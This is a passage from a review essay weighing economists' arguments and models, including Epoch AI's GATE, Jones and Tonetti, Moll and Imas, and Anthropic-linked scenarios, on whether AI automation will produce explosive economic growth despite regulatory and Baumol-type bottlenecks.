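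The July 2024 version of the review states its conclusion in two ways. The introduction gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. The final discussion calls explosive growth "about as likely as not", meaning 33–66%, if AI can do nearly all tasks. This second claim is weaker because such AI may never arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu say in a footnote that they find the stronger claim plausible but don't argue for it in the review. They consider any probability below 20% for the weaker claim unreasonably low.

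Dourado could accept even these odds without giving up his essay's argument, which concerned AI that falls well short of replacing people.

### Hammond's attack on the equations

Samuel Hammond objects to the growth models themselves in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He correctly notes that the threshold for d is as low as 0.68 only because r is 0.32. But he expects r to fall toward zero as AI researchers multiply and each one adds less. If r were zero, d would have to exceed 1, which copying existing factories can't achieve.

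This worry is fair, because Bloom and colleagues studied an economy that needed to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing steadily, while an explosive economy might double its effort every two or three years. The argument from cheap AI workers would still hold, since it doesn't depend on research. But Hammond goes too far when he writes that the model decouples technology from growth. In the model, when d is below 1, growth can't accelerate unless technology improves.

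Dourado also doubts that increasing returns in one business add up to increasing returns for a whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but customers eventually tire of pizza, and ideas for making it don't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. Time also limits consumption, since even a rich car collector has only 24 hours a day to drive. Erdil and Besiroglu give the same partial answer as Davidson, that output would grow many times over if everyone lived as the rich do now. But the rich also have large homes and a lot of medical care, so the industries Dourado sees as bottlenecks would have to expand.

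Hammond comes closest to Dourado when he discusses institutions. He notes that migrants from poor countries immediately close more than 40% of the wage gap with Americans, although their skills haven't changed. He infers that technology and institutions are the main reasons rich countries are rich. He doesn't find China's growth reassuring, because China started from a much lower base. He argues that anyone who expects growth to break through regulation is implicitly predicting "massive property rights violations and a broader institutional regime change". He still expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically for a time, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30%. The July 2024 version of the review doesn't list his critique in its references.

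### Clancy's "billion little bottlenecks"

In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu discussed whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would lead to explosive growth. They defined this as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance. Clancy gave it 10–20%, roughly the range that the review later called unreasonably low.

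Clancy argued that automation had a long history of not speeding up growth, and that the computing power used to train AI systems had risen about 100-million-fold in a decade with no visible effect on the economy. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes around them, while a general AI could take over many tasks at once. He expected that once there was enough computing power to automate the first 20% of tasks, there would be enough for 90% within a few decades.

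Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. These include the planning permission, environmental reviews and clinical trials that Dourado cites, as well as professional licenses, crops that take a season to grow, and jobs that a robot might have to learn at the speed of a human apprentice. He expected their combined effect, rather than any one of them, to prevent explosive growth, while the Baumol effect shrank the industries without bottlenecks.

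Besiroglu argued that companies could save time by testing a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and that simulations or better use of old data could replace some experiments. He also argued that a scarce material would matter only if it were vital, it had no substitute, and nobody could increase its supply about tenfold. A building permit is vital and has no legal substitute, but a legislature could increase the supply at almost no cost, so a shortage of permits is a different sort of problem from a shortage of a rare metal.

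Besiroglu was less sure about regulation. He repeated that the potential gains would create strong incentives to remove or bypass the rules. He also raised the possibility that people might lose political influence once their labor lost its value, so the owners of AI would shape the rules. He acknowledged "many unknowns", and by the end of the debate he put the probability of explosive growth at 25–75%.

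Clancy found many of these answers speculative and pointed out that the political ones are circular. AI would have to be immensely valuable before it could change politics in these ways, and the bottlenecks might keep it from becoming that valuable. The same problem arises with Dourado's industries. If voters will relax the rules on housing and medicine only after AI has made them much richer, and AI can't do that until they relax the rules, both changes could take a long time.

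## Estimates since 2025 of how far slow sectors limit growth

In 2023 Clancy and Besiroglu could only guess how much the bottlenecks would matter. Economists have since built models that estimate the effects of some of them. Their results range from growth staying near 2% a year for decades to growth exceeding 20% within a couple of years. Most of the gap comes from differences in how easily tasks can replace one another, how fast AI takes them over, and how quickly the economy can build the machines.

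### Epoch AI's simulation

In March 2025 Epoch AI published *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model of a loop in which investment in chips, data centers and research gives AI developers more "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks people do for pay. This raises output, part of which buys more compute. An imaginary planner who can see the future chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of consumption over time.

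The model's default substitution parameter (ρ in the two-good formula) is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.61. Slow tasks therefore limit overall output, but less than they would at the elasticities of 0.5 or one-third used in earlier arguments.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that, with the model's default settings, growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do between 50% and 70%. Growth usually still accelerated with much lower elasticities. They then added three obstacles at once. Investors gave even odds that AI would never get beyond 30% of tasks, AI developers captured only part of the value they created and so invested less, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive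 at around full automation. Potlogea and Ho concluded that Baumol effects are overrated and that growth accelerates more easily than they had thought.

The speed depends on enormous investment. In the default run, the world spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of its output, and output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth rate extremely unlikely. Adding the first two obstacles lowers the initial investment to about 15% of output, still far above actual investment in AI. World growth in October 2026 was around 3%, according to Business Standard's *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits* (2026). This doesn't cleanly test the model, because the world never invested on that scale. But Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why it didn't, and they allow that investors may see something the model leaves out.

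Regulation is the model's most important omission for Dourado's argument. The model limits how fast anyone can add capital, and users can include a fixed input such as land, but it has no permits, licenses or local vetoes. Potlogea and Ho mention regulation only as something investors may fear. So the finding about Baumol effects concerns tasks that AI hasn't yet learned to do, not tasks that AI can do but regulation forbids. The model also leaves out the slow spread of technology between firms and the special difficulty of robotics, as well as some sources of faster growth, including productivity gains unrelated to AI.

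In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI that could replace a remote worker to arrive in about 2045, but they still thought the economy would eventually double every year or two. They doubted that AI research alone could bring this about. Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", since many other things had to improve alongside engines.

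### Weak links in the data

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti start from past automation instead. In their model, an industry needs many tasks, and either machines or people can do each one. For *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they had a ChatGPT research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate what share of them machines did in each decade. For American private business, the estimated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

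Jones and Tonetti combine these estimates with official data on productivity and incomes, and calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, with machines still getting better at what they already did, at least 87% of later TFP growth would not have happened. The gains came mostly from moving more tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

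They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Estimates of how easily capital can replace labor mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower, because those estimates also include firms handing tasks from people to machines. They also note that chips have become much more powerful since 2000, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers and related technology has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. This is what one would expect if plentiful computing can't replace the other things production needs.

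The table gives the two-good formula's ceilings on output for this elasticity and for Epoch AI's, when one part of the economy is stuck.

| Stuck part's initial share of spending | Ceiling at 0.61, as in *GATE* | Ceiling at 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 20% | 12 times | 2 times |
| 5% | 100 times | 3.6 times |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, even a small sector with stagnant productivity rules out a decade of explosive growth. By the same reasoning, Jones and Tonetti find that making a third of the economy, roughly all cognitive work, infinitely productive would raise output by a little under 20%.

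Their simulations let automation speed up research as well as production. In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In the other scenario, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks.

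These numbers come from a preliminary draft dated March 29, 2026, and they have changed between versions. The abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reproduced in February put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more, while the March draft puts it at 3. By July the fastest path reached 13% in 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) on Peter McCluskey's blog, Bayesian Investor. McCluskey, who had previously argued that chips alone could speed up growth, expects at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner.

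Whether growth eventually runs away depends on a measure of increasing returns, Φ, which plays the same role as the threshold in Epoch AI's 2023 review:

Φ ≈ [h + x/(1−σ)] / g

Here h is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity at a task, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5%. The share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year is x, and g is the growth rate of total output, 3%. Growth accelerates without limit if Φ is above 1. For American business x is 1.7%, which makes Φ just under 1, and for the computer industry x is about 4%, which makes Φ about 2.

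The slow path is therefore close to runaway growth. If the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth on that path eventually climbs to 19% a year, though this takes far longer than a century. Using the elasticity of 0.61 in the formula and changing nothing else raises Φ to 1.6, so ordinary automation would eventually be enough for runaway growth. Jones and Tonetti have better evidence for a low elasticity than Davidson or Benjamin Jones offered in their exchange. But that evidence comes from an economy in which people did the tasks that machines couldn't, so it is less informative about one in which machines can do nearly everything.

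Dominic Coey makes a broader version of this complaint in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to an earlier draft that put output 4% higher by 2040. He objects that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at the worst bottlenecks, and AI can't specifically improve AI. The model's settings come from decades of data, so they can't reflect what AI has learned to do in the last few years, such as making researchers more productive.

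Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a kind of labor that investment can multiply. Machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task, so digital workers would matter only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or improved faster. His point about joint work is stronger. The model assigns each task to either a machine or a person, so better machines never help people do the bottleneck tasks, even though many people now use AI to help with their own work. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Directing research at bottlenecks would also do little about the ones Dourado describes, such as zoning approvals, which research can't provide.

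### Where the capital would come from

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are very optimistic about AI's abilities, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call growth rates above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline and make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

They recommend imagining how much richer people will become, and only then choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be extraordinary for a rich country. Growth of 16.6% a year would make the economy ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

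In their view, double-digit growth needs five things. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than shifting toward messy jobs, personal services and goods that need scarce materials. Firms must be willing to invest and have customers for the extra output. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of value, and AI has to speed up technology by automating research. The second condition concerns the Baumol effect. The list doesn't name regulation, but a town that blocks construction would violate the first condition by slowing the spread of automation. The last condition may be unnecessary, because Erdil and Besiroglu argue that cheap AI workers could push growth past 30% without any new technology.

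Moll and Imas grant that a textbook model can produce a growth explosion once capital replaces labor. How fast capital accumulates is simple arithmetic:

growth of capital = investment share × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti consider a typical economy, which invests 20% of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. Its capital grows by 20%/2.5 − 5%, or 3% a year. To grow by 15% a year, the economy would have to invest half of its output or get 2.5 times as much output from each dollar of capital. To grow by 30%, it would have to invest 87.5% or get more than four times as much.

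Cheap AI workers might make capital that productive, and they would if the computing power to match a brain cost $15,000, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's figure. But data centers are a small part of the capital stock, and houses, roads and factories don't get cheaper as fast as chips do.

Growth also depends on saving. In an automation model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, growth is either 11.7% or 2.2% a year depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). But in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns that if more saving leads investment to take a growing share of output, the consumer market shrinks relative to output, which reduces the return on developing AI.

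Moll has bet on his view with Andrew Ho, who put up most of their stake. They wagered $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others that US output per person will not rise 15% above its previous peak within any single year through 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. At those odds, Moll's side should expect a profit only if the chance of such growth is below 20%, so the bet supports a weaker claim than "extremely unlikely".

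### Fifteen percent by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for the American economy without assigning them probabilities. The AI company Anthropic's research institute published it in the same month as Moll and Imas's essay.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
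| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |

The elasticity between tasks is 0.5 in all three scenarios, so it can't explain the differences between them. AI raises TFP by approximately the product of labor's 60% share of income, the values in the first two rows, and the logarithm of the productivity gain. The last three factors are each between 2.5 and 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, so the effect is 20 times as large.

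The pace of automation also explains much of the difference from Jones's other paper. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over nearly 9% of the remaining human tasks each year from mid-2026 to 2030, about five times the historical rate for American business and twice the rate for the computer industry. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that this would probably require AI that improves itself, and that some economists who reviewed the model considered the scenario a thought experiment.

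The extreme scenario also requires 56% more capital than the economy would otherwise have. Capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of output, so the extra is worth about two years of American GDP. Building it between mid-2026 and 2030 would take more than half of a normal year's GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues don't model saving, and they allow for money from abroad. They assume that each 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less than that. If supply increases by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher instead of 32%. Moll and Imas's doubts about investment have the most force here.

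Some of what the model leaves out would raise growth. It has no advanced robots, and AI adds very little to the discovery of new ideas by 2030. The model accounts for regulation only through the share of work done with AI, which is an assumption. It also moves displaced office workers into jobs such as construction and personal care, and assumes that more people in those jobs means more output. Anthropic suggests that AI could speed up the design and permitting of infrastructure, allowing more construction projects to go ahead. Dourado would probably reply that neighbors could still sue even if permitting were faster.

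### The American economy so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper written mostly in June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still looked small. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. But investment in data centers has risen steeply enough to raise memory chip prices and even headline inflation. Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting productivity gains later.

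According to Business Standard, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said in October 2026 that investment in AI infrastructure was also supporting global growth despite an energy supply shock. Such investment can support growth before it raises productivity, because GDP includes a data center in the year it is built, even if its AI never makes anyone more productive.

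The five largest American technology firms spent about $380 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasters expect about twice as much in 2026. The increase equals about 1.2% of US GDP, which is roughly the most it could add directly to a year's growth. The actual contribution is smaller, because some of the spending happens abroad and much of the equipment is imported.

None of this shows what full automation would do. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of people's work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. At the productivity gains they assume, this would have raised TFP by about 0.3% in total, too little to notice in national statistics. Dourado and Davidson could both have expected such a small effect so far. On Jones and Tonetti's slow path, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for the next 75 years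 as one that will always leave 3% of tasks to people.

The next few years should be more informative, at least about AI that falls short of full automation. Almost all of the difference between the Anthropic Institute's scenarios appears after 2027. In the substantial scenario, TFP growth reaches 2.3% a year by 2030, a little faster than the 1920–1973 rate that Dourado wants to restore.
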